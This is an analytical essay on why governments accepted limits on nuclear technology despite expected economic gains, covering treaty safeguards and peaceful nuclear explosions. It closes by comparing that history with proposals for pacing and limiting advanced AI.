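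The treaty almost lost its compulsory safeguards because of the dispute. Late in 1967 Philip Farley, a senior State Department official, argued that they weren't worth the damage to American relations with West Germany and Italy. Henry Owen, who led the department's policy planning, wanted the treaty only to recommend safeguards unless the Soviets accepted the latest American wording by 15 January 1968. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency insisted on compulsory safeguards, partly because Congress's atomic energy committee strongly supported them. On 15 January Roshchin offered to accept the American text, and the co-chairmen published a complete draft three days later.

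Fear of losing markets clearly made it harder to agree on this single article and helped stretch the bargaining to a year. Another obstacle was that Euratom's members also valued it as a symbol of European unity.

### The 1971 inspection rules

The treaty left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA, which gave industrial countries a second chance to bargain. When West Germany signed in November 1969, its government made ratification depend on those details. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), a collection of the German reservations published by an association of lawyers against nuclear arms, includes a demand that verification not affect the rights of Euratom and its members. Ozga lists other conditions, including that safeguards follow the flow of material at "strategic points" and that their cost not fall unfairly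 on countries without nuclear weapons.

The idea of strategic points came largely from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, in West Germany. The IAEA would measure nuclear material where it entered, left or passed a few important places in a plant, instead of letting inspectors walk through the plant. The Soviet Union disliked the idea but accepted it after the West Germans made clear they wouldn't join the treaty without it.

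Negotiators worked out a model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971, and the IAEA's board approved it in April. The agency published it under the code INFCIRC/153. The system depends on accounting. Each plant consists of one or more areas, and for each area the operator reports the opening stock $I_0$, the amount received $R$, the amount sent out $D$ and the closing stock $I_1$. The material unaccounted for is

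$$U = (I_0 + R) - (D + I_1)$$

Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved material between visits. If $U$ is larger than measurement errors can explain, the agency has to ask where the material went. Routine inspections are limited to the strategic points, but the agency can request a special inspection beyond them.

The model also contains several protections for companies:

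- The agency must work in a way that fits prudent management of the plant and must not publish commercial secrets.
- A country can require inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on the country's own premises, so that no copies leave.
- Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, which spares most mining and ore processing.
- The agency pays for inspections from its regular budget, so the inspected country doesn't bear the cost alone.

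Industrial countries didn't get everything they wanted. Japan proposed abolishing unannounced inspections and letting countries install their own monitoring instruments while the agency's inspectors only watched. The final text included neither restriction. Hungary warned that the emphasis on minimizing inspections could make the system less effective.

Hungary had a point. If a plant processes 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 20 kilograms, enough for two bombs, without any theft. The possible error grows with the size of the plant, so as the industry expanded, accounts alone became less able to show that no plutonium was missing.

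The system also relied on countries to declare their material. Italy's representative said he could not conceive of the IAEA concerning itself with undeclared material. That seemed sensible to countries worried about their industries, but Iraq later ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives it more access in countries that choose to accept it.

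The 1971 rules covered far more plants than the rules of the 1950s but gave inspectors less freedom inside each one. Countries with large industries probably cared more about the limits on inspectors. Ozga concludes that these countries kept control to a minimum mainly to protect industry, which fits their proposals. The rules also gave the Euratom countries enough of a basis to reach their own agreement with the IAEA in 1973. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976.

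### Whether the treaty limited the expected gain

Governments without nuclear weapons arguably accepted a limit even though they expected a lot from nuclear power. They agreed to let foreign inspectors into every civilian plant that handled nuclear material, when many of their politicians and industrialists thought this could expose secrets and lose them sales. Companies in the weapon states didn't have to accept the same inspections, apart from those that Johnson and the British volunteered. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, but nobody could be sure of that in 1968.

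The alternative is that the treaty restrained only the weapon and protected the gain. A country that signed could still build reactors, enrich uranium, extract plutonium and export all of these technologies. Article IV made this explicit. In the inequality from the 1950s,

$$S + A > M + G$$

the negotiators spent three years making $G$, the gain a country gives up, as small as possible. They also tried to increase $A$, the value of the help it gets, by promising technology and fuel.

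Full inspection under the treaty was a real burden on the nuclear industry, but it did not limit how large the industry could become. The treaty did prohibit one expected economic use of nuclear energy, since countries without nuclear weapons gave up making their own explosives for peaceful purposes, though the nuclear powers promised to provide the explosions as a service. Such explosions were a small part of what West Germany or Japan hoped to earn from nuclear energy.

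A defender of the uniqueness claim could even argue that the negotiation supports it. Concern about fairly minor threats to the expected gain, such as spying by inspectors, nearly led negotiators to drop compulsory safeguards. Governments would probably have resisted a ban on national enrichment plants much more strongly. The two co-chairmen never seriously proposed one, even though such plants were the most dangerous part of the civilian industry.

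As the treaty neared approval, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, the analyst concluded that the United States would have to maintain a global presence so that vulnerable countries didn't feel pressed to do this. The treaty had this gap because of the economic promise of nuclear power, and American military power was supposed to make up for it.

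But the promise also made signing more attractive. A country that wanted reactors gained a recognised right to them by signing, and buyers in Europe and Japan depended heavily on American enriched uranium. The West German finance minister, Franz Josef Strauß, thought Washington was exploiting this dependence. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (Strauß, 1967), he wrote that the United States had allegedly threatened to withdraw nuclear fuel, and urged the chancellor not to give in to "American blackmail".

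It's unclear whether anyone made the threat. The official record contains evidence against it from at least one occasion in 1968, when the AEC insisted on removing a passage hinting that Euratom's future fuel supply would depend on an agreement with the IAEA, because it thought the hint might make an agreement less likely. American officials had leverage over European reactor programmes but were wary of using it openly.

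### Security guarantees and superpower pressure

Governments may have signed for reasons that had little to do with economics. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that alliance guarantees, international controls and the threat of sanctions all helped limit the spread of weapons, and that a growing norm against acquiring them may have mattered more. He compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". If he is right, the treaty's terms account for only part of the restraint that followed.

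West Germany is the clearest case for a security explanation. It had promised its allies in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons, and it relied on American forces for protection. The United States kept nuclear weapons on West German territory, and the treaty did not require their removal. The American ambassador, George McGhee, called the country "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"*. The military advantage that a country in this position would give up, $M$, was therefore smaller than it looked.

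Many of its politicians nevertheless thought $M$ was large. After listing the economic complaints, Hughes judged that they did not "reach to the heart" of the opposition. West Germans resented having a lower status than Britain and France and suspected that the superpowers had made a deal behind their backs. Some wanted to keep the option of a joint European nuclear force. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, said the treaty would "institutionalize inequality". An American government paper in the National Security Archive traced German problems with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently without progress towards reunification.

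These are American interpretations of motives that Germans mostly didn't state. A politician who wanted to keep the option of a bomb could hardly say so in public, and commercial objections were a respectable substitute, so the public debate may have overstated the economic fears. But American officials badly wanted the treaty and might have found it convenient to regard its critics' economic complaints as a cover.

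Strauß's letter to the chancellor is useful because he did not write it for the public. He called the treaty a tool of a "super-cartel of the world powers" and warned that it would destroy Europe's hopes of unification and the remaining spirit of NATO. Apart from the alleged fuel threat, he did not mention commerce. As a former minister for nuclear affairs, he knew the industry well and could easily have made the commercial case if he had thought it the strongest.

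The timing of the opposition also suggests that security was the main obstacle. By March 1968 the co-chairmen had accepted a safeguards article acceptable to Euratom and several other German suggestions. If markets had been the main obstacle, opposition should have weakened from then on. It did for a few months, but the disagreement in Bonn grew worse after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. The invasion had not changed the market for reactors. Australian diplomats reported in *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* that security fears had increased opposition among Christian Democrats and reduced the Social Democrats' enthusiasm.

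Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger's main concern was also the Soviet Union. In April 1967 he told Vice President Hubert Humphrey that it was the source of his problem with the treaty, according to the US Embassy Bonn's *Vice President's Visit III* (1967). West Germany signed only after the September 1969 election made Brandt chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with eastern Europe and had argued that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on signing.

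Superpower pressure is harder to measure. The Soviet Union had told the Americans that it would not complete its own ratification until West Germany joined, which made Bonn's signature valuable. According to the Wilson Center, many West Germans thought their country had no real choice. The Center also quotes an American diplomat as saying that among 50 or 60 leading politicians and officials "there is not one who supports the NPT". This was an exaggeration, since Hughes had described Herbert Wehner, a Social Democratic minister, as plainly in favour. But if West Germany signed because refusing would have isolated it, its signature is weak evidence of what the government thought of the terms.

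The list of countries that stayed out also supports the security explanation. If fear for the nuclear industry had been decisive, the countries with the most advanced industries should have refused. Yet Canada, Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan all eventually joined, while Israel and India, which had much smaller civilian industries, did not. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, said his country could not make a 25-year commitment while surrounded by hostile neighbours. In April 1968 an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing, apparently because of domestic politics.

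Brazil doesn't fit this pattern well because it faced no comparable military threat. Its government mainly objected that the treaty would restrict its technological development, especially its right to make peaceful nuclear explosives. Brazil had almost no nuclear industry in 1968, so the economic gain it wanted to protect was a distant hope. That hope, probably along with prestige and rivalry with Argentina, kept it out of the treaty until 1998. Brazil is still the best evidence from these years that expected economic gain could stop a government from accepting a limit.

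Economic motives most clearly affected the treaty's terms. No country needed inspections limited to strategic points, or protection for trade secrets, to feel safer from nuclear attack. West Germany, Italy and Japan also waited years to ratify, until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do in their plants. Military concerns alone cannot easily explain that delay, since the three countries' alliances with the United States had changed little in the meantime.

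## How peaceful nuclear explosions came to be prohibited, 1968 to 1996

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build nuclear explosives, even to dig a harbour or free natural gas. They accepted this in 1968, while the United States was still studying whether to dig a canal with nuclear explosives and less than seven months after it first used a nuclear explosion to release gas from rock. In return, the nuclear powers promised in Article V to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

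### The promise in Article V

The negotiators banned peaceful explosives because they saw no way to separate them from bombs. Both need the same fissile material, and a country that fires a peaceful explosive successfully learns that its bomb design works. Livermore developed special explosives for Plowshare that were cleaner or slimmer but no less destructive, and an army would probably have considered those changes improvements. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) describes a gas-well explosive less than 200 millimetres wide. The AEC fired three of them in Colorado in 1973, and each released 33 kilotons, about twice the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

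The first drafts of the treaty, in 1965, did not mention peaceful explosions. India and Brazil argued that every country should be free to make its own devices for such explosions. In March 1967 the United States answered with five principles, listed in a Soviet diplomat's history of the talks on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The nuclear powers would provide explosions once these became practical and economic, and would keep control of the devices. They would work through an international body and charge as little as possible, excluding research costs. They would also consult other countries about amending the 1963 test ban, which was an obstacle to most large excavations.

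The August 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions only in its preamble. Mexico turned this promise into an article, but the January 1968 version merely obliged countries "to co-operate", and India objected that "there is no binding commitment" (Shaker 2016). The final text is stronger because each party undertakes to take "appropriate measures to ensure" that countries without nuclear weapons receive the potential benefits.

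Even so, the AEC told Congress in 1970 that the article did not commit the United States to develop any particular use or to spend any particular amount of time or effort. Seaborg planned a commercial service in which customers would pay the AEC to make the device, transport it, place it underground and fire it. American officials held that the duty covered only uses that already worked, so the United States did not have to carry out experiments abroad and the promise had value only if the technology succeeded.

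Governments also disagreed about who should benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted to reserve the service for countries that had joined the treaty, while Brazil and India wanted it open to every member of the IAEA. In 1975 the treaty's first review conference agreed that countries outside the treaty could have it too. Shaker thinks the nuclear powers hoped this would dissuade countries like Brazil from building their own explosives. India replied that the arrangement would give the nuclear powers a permanent monopoly on the technology.

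The IAEA adopted guidelines for observing peaceful explosions in 1972 and set up an office for the subject in 1974. Some governments had ideas for projects, such as a harbour in Madagascar and copper mining in India. But according to the Soviet diplomat, no country ever formally asked for an explosion, because of the danger of contamination and the lack of a convincing need.

Article V probably made the treaty easier to accept, because a country that signed could still obtain peaceful nuclear explosions from a nuclear-weapon state. For most governments, this was nearly as good as making their own devices. Brazil disagreed and continued to claim the right to make its own.

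### The American gas wells

Some natural gas sits in rock so dense that it barely flows to a well. Engineers hoped to free it with underground nuclear explosions, which leave chimneys of broken rock. A 1967 study cited by Pell estimated that this could add at least 18 years to the national gas supply at a fraction of the usual cost. The 1963 treaty allowed such deep explosions, and gas companies and the government tried them three times.

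| Test | Date | Yield | Gas | Main contaminants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy, New Mexico | December 1967 | 29 kilotons | More than nearby ordinary wells | Tritium |
| Rulison, Colorado | September 1969 | 40 kilotons | Nearly 6 million cubic metres in one month | Tritium |
| Rio Blanco, Colorado | May 1973 | Three of 33 kilotons | None in the top chimney | Caesium-137, strontium-90 |

Rulison was the most promising. In one month its well produced as much gas as the region would normally have yielded in six years. But American producers were getting about 17 cents for a thousand cubic feet of gas in 1969, so that month's output was worth only about $36,000. The AEC's 1964 price for a much smaller explosive, of 10 kilotons, was $350,000. Even at the well's best rate, the gas would have taken about ten months to cover the price of that explosive, not including the cost of drilling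 more than two and a half kilometres down. The whole experiment was meant to cost $6.5 million, with industry paying 90%, and Pell reports that the oil company involved spent nearly double the original estimate.

The AEC did not permit the company to sell Rulison's gas, which contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that operators can't filter out. Rio Blanco went worse, because its three explosions formed separate cavities instead of the single tall chimney planned. It cost $8.9 million, of which private companies paid 85%.

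Nordyke, who had been a director at Livermore, judges the programme less harshly. He writes that engineers had cut the expected radiation dose from commercial use of the gas to less than 1% of natural background, but that the American public would not accept any radioactivity in a product. Both accounts can be right, because even a small dose makes the gas hard to sell. Nordyke also acknowledges that the method needed hundreds of wells over several decades to be profitable, which deterred investors. In 1976 an official of the agency that had taken over the AEC's research called the method "not commercially attractive", and the government ended Plowshare the next year.

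The United States gave up on nuclear gas wells because of cost and public opinion, about twenty years before it signed a treaty banning them.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet officials originally scoffed at Plowshare. In 1958 their chief delegate at a conference in Geneva called it a cover for weapons tests. But in January 1965 the Soviet Union began a programme of its own, and by 1988 it had carried out 122 peaceful explosions by Nordyke's count. The Soviet diplomat's count is 124. Nordyke breaks his figure down by purpose:

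| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Mapping deep rock with seismic waves | 39 |
| Storage cavities, mostly in salt | 25 |
| Making heavy elements | 13 |
| Increasing oil production | 12 |
| Digging reservoirs, canals and dams | 10 |
| Increasing gas production | 9 |
| Putting out gas-well fires | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

Five of these uses went beyond experiments into industrial practice in the Soviet Union, whereas none did in the United States. Graves, who had run the American army's cratering work, thought the Soviet programme was perhaps more successful because the Soviet Union had so much land and fewer problems with the public.

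Some results were impressive. At the Grachevka oil field, engineers set off three explosions in 1965 and reported output about 40% above the previous forecast. At a Siberian gas field, a well that had yielded 3,000 to 5,000 cubic metres a day yielded more than 100,000 after a 15-kiloton explosion nearby in 1976.

These figures measure output, not profit. Soviet ministries did not need to earn back their costs as an American gas company did, and the weapons laboratories that supplied the explosives had their own reasons to keep the programme going. The figures also leave out the damage some projects caused. After two explosions at the Osinskii oil field in 1969, engineers reported 30–60% more oil. But according to a Russian scientist whom Nordyke cites, caesium and strontium later spread to about 65 wells, and local refineries refused the oil.

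The largest expected saving came from a canal meant to carry water from the Pechora river, which flows to the Arctic, south towards the shrinking Caspian Sea. Soviet planners wanted to dig the central 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear explosives and estimated this would cost a third to a half as much as ordinary digging. The state planning agency approved the canal in 1969. A trial in February 1971 used three 15-kiloton explosives to dig a trench 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but the wet ground slumped in and left it only 10 to 15 metres deep. The United States and Sweden detected the fallout and complained that it broke the 1963 treaty.

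Soviet scientists kept promoting the canal for years and wanted to reach an "understanding" with the Americans on how such projects could fit the 1963 treaty. In the mid-1980s the government largely abandoned the plan. Nordyke attributes this to worries about the effects of moving so much Arctic water, while the Soviet diplomat says that the fallout would have crossed the border and violated the treaty. If the diplomat is right, the treaty prevented a project that its planners thought would save a great deal of money. The two explanations could both be true, but the Soviet Union dropped all of the river diversion, including the parts that needed no explosives.

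### India's test and the treaties of 1974 and 1976

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on such devices did not apply to it. The official explanation had some basis, since Indian scientists had talked about using explosions to mine copper. But according to records published by the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had opposed the treaty to keep open the option of producing nuclear weapons. India never mined any copper this way, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly.

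India's test supported the reasoning behind the ban, because it showed that a country could make a bomb without admitting to a weapons programme. It also made other governments more suspicious of any exemption for peaceful explosions.

Two months later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Without a matching limit on peaceful explosions, either country could have tested a larger weapon and claimed the explosion was peaceful. The two governments therefore signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty in 1976. It limited each explosion to 150 kilotons but allowed groups with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons if the other side could measure every explosion in the group. For groups above 150 kilotons, the country conducting the explosions had to admit foreign observers with their own instruments.

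Soviet negotiators insisted on the allowance for group explosions, and Nordyke writes that they repeatedly gave the Pechora canal as the reason. The canal plan called for firing up to 20 explosives at once, with a combined yield of up to 3 megatons, an average of 150 kilotons each. The treaty would have forced them to fire smaller groups but would not have ruled out the canal.

The yield limit in the 1976 treaty would have ruled out the American plan for a canal in Panama. *The Nuclear Testing Program* puts that plan at about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons, or an average of 480 kilotons. The United States had already dropped the plan by 1976, so its negotiators gave up nothing they still wanted. The Soviet government still hoped to benefit from peaceful explosions and adjusted the limit to protect that possibility.

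But that hope also helped the negotiators. The Soviet Union had refused for thirty years to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, but in 1976 it agreed to accept observers, probably because it wanted to carry out the large group explosions that required them. Observers were never needed, because neither country set off a group that large. Neither government ratified the two treaties until 1990, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

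### China and the 1996 treaty

The Soviet programme ended in 1989, when the country halted weapons tests to support its call for a worldwide ban and extended the halt to peaceful explosions. By the time a United Nations conference in Geneva began negotiating a complete test ban in January 1994, neither country with experience of peaceful explosions was still carrying them out. Russia had reservations about banning them completely, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, but it was China that fought for an exemption.

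China had never carried out a peaceful explosion. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". A Chinese general accepted that the American and Soviet programmes had brought little economic benefit but said this was no reason to ban the technology. China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers should use it, under strict monitoring.

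According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute, most delegates and observers at first assumed that China would trade the exemption for peaceful explosions for something it wanted more. They had some reason to think so, since China was still testing weapons, but they became less sure as China staked more of its prestige on the issue.

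India complicated the negotiations further by proposing that any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion should have the same right, which would have placed India alongside the nuclear powers. In February 1996, Iran offered a compromise that would allow a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the treaty's members agreed that the benefits were real. Several delegations liked this because they expected that no proposed explosion would ever get enough votes.

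Campaigners persuaded many delegations that the compromise was dangerous even if nobody ever used it, because a weapons laboratory could justify years of design work by saying it was trying to develop an explosive with no military value. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico turned against the idea, and by the end of March most of the conference opposed it.

On 6 June Sha said China could accept a "temporary ban". His delegation wanted every review conference to consider lifting it. Canada had little sympathy, and its delegate rejected "the concept of so-called peaceful nuclear explosions" at a June meeting (Conference on Disarmament, *CD PV.738*, 1996). But Canadian diplomats helped China find wording that other countries would tolerate, and the chairman put it into his draft on 28 June.

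Article I of the treaty bans any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Under Article VIII, a member can ask a review conference to consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The conference would have to agree by consensus to recommend an amendment, which would have to exclude any military benefit. A separate amendment conference would also have to reach consensus. One country could therefore block the amendment at either stage, which makes it harder to adopt than any other change to the treaty. China could tell its public that it had kept the option, though it had very little chance of using it.

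President Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, but it has not entered into force because all 44 countries that it lists as having nuclear technology must ratify it first. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The first review conference is due ten years after the treaty takes effect, so no country has yet been able to use China's clause.

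Current disputes over the treaty are about weapons. American senators who defeated it in 1999 argued that it would hold back the country's arsenal and that rivals would cheat. The United States now accuses China of a very low-yield test in June 2020, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive. In late 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Neither country had resumed testing by the treaty's anniversary in September 2026.

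### Which came first, the ban or the lost hope

The order of events varies by country:

| Limit | Who gave something up | Whether they still expected a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 ban on making peaceful explosives | Countries without nuclear weapons | Some did, and the nuclear powers promised them the explosions as a service |
| 1976 limits on yield | United States | Hardly |
| 1976 limits on yield | Soviet Union | Yes, and it kept most of what its canal needed |
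| 1989 halt | Soviet Union | Partly, since the canal was dead but other uses were not |
| 1996 ban | China | It said so, and got a clause for reopening the question |

The American case is the least useful for arguing that governments will give up an expected gain. The United States lost interest in peaceful explosions in the 1970s, so it gave up nothing it valued when it signed a ban in 1996. A defender of the uniqueness claim could fairly say that the United States banned peaceful explosions only after they had failed.

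The Soviet halt of 1989 is harder to explain that way. The government wanted a ban on weapons tests, so it stopped a programme that still had several working industrial uses, before hope for it had gone. The sacrifice was modest, though, because the industries could continue with other methods. Soviet engineers could make storage caverns by dissolving salt with water and map deep rock with ordinary explosives, though at greater expense or with weaker signals.

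If Sha meant what he said, China accepted a ban on a technology it thought might help meet its demand for energy. But it had no programme and no project in mind, so it mostly gave up the option of using the technology later. The long fight over the clause suggests that a government can delay an agreement for months over even so speculative a gain when its prestige is at stake.

Later events are also evidence of how much there was to gain from peaceful explosions. The treaty that bans them has not taken legal effect, and the 1976 treaty would still let Russia and the United States carry them out underground, but neither has done so since 1988. Respect for the ban may partly explain this. But Russia has revoked its ratification and threatened to test weapons, and it still has not resumed using nuclear explosions to extract gas, probably because its government thinks there is little money in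 it.

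## How the comparison with AI holds up

Governments sometimes accepted limits on nuclear technology while they still expected to profit from it. This is evidence about AI only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that affect such decisions. In the earlier inequality, $S + A > M + G$, a country weighs the security $S$ and the help $A$ a limit brings against the military advantage $M$ and the economic gain $G$ it gives up. AI could be harder to restrain because $G$ is larger, because powerful companies already own much of it, because a limit on the dangerous uses would also restrict the profitable ones, or because governments have seen too little harm to value $S$ highly.

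### How large the gain could be

Free fuel for American power stations would have been worth about 0.5% of national income, calculated by multiplying the share of income spent on electricity by the proportion of that spending saved. The same formula gives AI a much higher potential value, because AI could do or speed up people's work, and pay for work is roughly 60% of US national income. AI could match the value of free atomic fuel by saving less than 1% of the country's labour costs.

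Some economists have nevertheless estimated small gains. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the same formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2025. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of the economy's tasks, but that using it would be profitable within ten years for only about a quarter of those, or 4.6% of the total. He estimated that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035.

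| Case | Share of the economy affected | Cost saving | Gain in national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fuel for US power stations, 1952 | 1.2% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Acemoglu's estimate for AI over ten years | 4.6% | 14% | 0.7% |
| AI cuts all labour costs by a tenth | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| AI cuts all labour costs by a quarter | 60% | 25% | 15% |

By Acemoglu's estimate, AI is worth about as much as free atomic fuel would have been. That estimate is probably too low now, because it relied on evidence about much weaker AI tools. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had struggled to write a single sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

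Sustaining the growth of 10–20% a year that Amodei suggests would require AI to do a great deal of work that nobody does now, such as research that would otherwise have taken decades. Taken literally, the formula can't give a gain of more than 60%, even if all labour became free. An economy growing at 10% a year would pass that point in about five years, and one growing at 20% in under three. The Cowles researchers looked for new industries that atomic power might create and found few. There is a stronger case for expecting new industries from AI, but that is still a forecast.

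The cost of a limit also depends on whether it forbids AI or only slows it. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and a limit put the whole economy six weeks behind that path. National income would be about 0.9% lower than without the limit (8% × 6/52) for as long as the fast growth lasted. That is nearly twice the cost of giving up free atomic fuel. Under Penn Wharton's forecast, in which AI adds about 0.15% a year, the same delay would cost less than 0.02% of national income.

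People who share Amodei's expectations are right to think that slowing AI is expensive in a way that limiting nuclear energy never was. But the same expectations raise $S$, because a model capable enough to transform the economy could do more damage if it went wrong or someone misused it. President Johnson argued similarly when he cited the growth of nuclear power as a reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large $G$ makes a limit unattractive only if $S$ doesn't grow too, and the uniqueness claim usually omits this.

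### Money already committed

In the 1950s, the gains from nuclear power were still mostly forecasts. McKinney's panel expected US companies to sell $27 billion of atomic power equipment between 1960 and 1980, more than $300 billion in today's prices. Hardly anyone had yet bought shares because of that forecast, so few people would have lost money if a treaty had prevented those sales.

AI companies already have customers and investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion of private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Before selling shares to the public, the company also claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy, and it had just had two profitable quarters in a row,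 according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

These valuations are also mostly forecasts, since two profitable quarters can't justify $2 trillion. But shareholders already count the forecast gains as part of their wealth, and they lose that wealth as soon as investors expect less, so they have a strong reason to oppose a limit on AI before any of the gains arrive.

The reactor boom of the late 1960s is a better comparison than the 1950s, because utilities had ordered 75 plants by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. It does not fully answer the objection, since the treaty did not restrict those orders. No international nuclear agreement sharply cut back an industry that was already profitable.

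Domestic rules did constrain nuclear power. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, US utilities faced slower and more expensive licensing for plants they had already committed to build, even though they had shareholders and political influence. But courts and regulators imposed these burdens one country at a time, which is easier than getting rival governments to agree.

Investors may also object less to a short delay than the uniqueness claim implies. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares may have been recovering anyway. A delay of a few weeks is very different from a legal ceiling on what the company can sell.

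### Who owns the technology

Until 1954 the US government owned most of the atomic industry and could restrict it without fighting shareholders. Private companies now own the leading AI models and help write the rules. In June 2026 one leading developer published a blueprint for federal regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the blueprint would write provisions from state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then override the states. It would also strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models.

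Unlike a government monopoly, a private company that slows down alone may lose its customers, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down together. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

In the nuclear case, however, state ownership put interested parties inside the government. For example, Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed Nixon for a looser reading of the test ban. An AI company's lobbyist can ask for such things, but Seaborg ran the agency that advised the president on them.

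Several private owners have also asked for limits, but people disagree about whether to trust them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he argues that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. A leader can gain from rules that hold everyone in place, just as the United States would have kept its lead during the transition in Baruch's plan. That is a good reason for an outside body to write the rules, but a weaker reason to have none, because a limit that benefits the leader can still make everyone safer.

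### Whether a limit can spare the profitable uses

Governments could restrict bombs while letting reactors spread, but an AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into the bank. AI has no equivalent of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but not a bomb. This is probably the most serious difference between the two cases, because most nuclear limits succeeded by keeping $G$ small.

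The nuclear division was partly legal, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries own enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material, as long as inspectors could check them. The 1946 consultants had instead drawn their line between dangerous and safe activities.

Amodei now proposes to divide AI by activity too. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build still better ones. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists "speed limits" on this process among five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a more general pacing of progress. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and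 may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Such a rule could in principle preserve most of the revenue, since customers could use the new model for ordinary work during the wait. But Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), which directly restricts their economic use. The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't believe a limit on research use is enough by itself.

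In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Customers pay for capability, so the proposal would limit something the companies expect to sell.

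A limit on capability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

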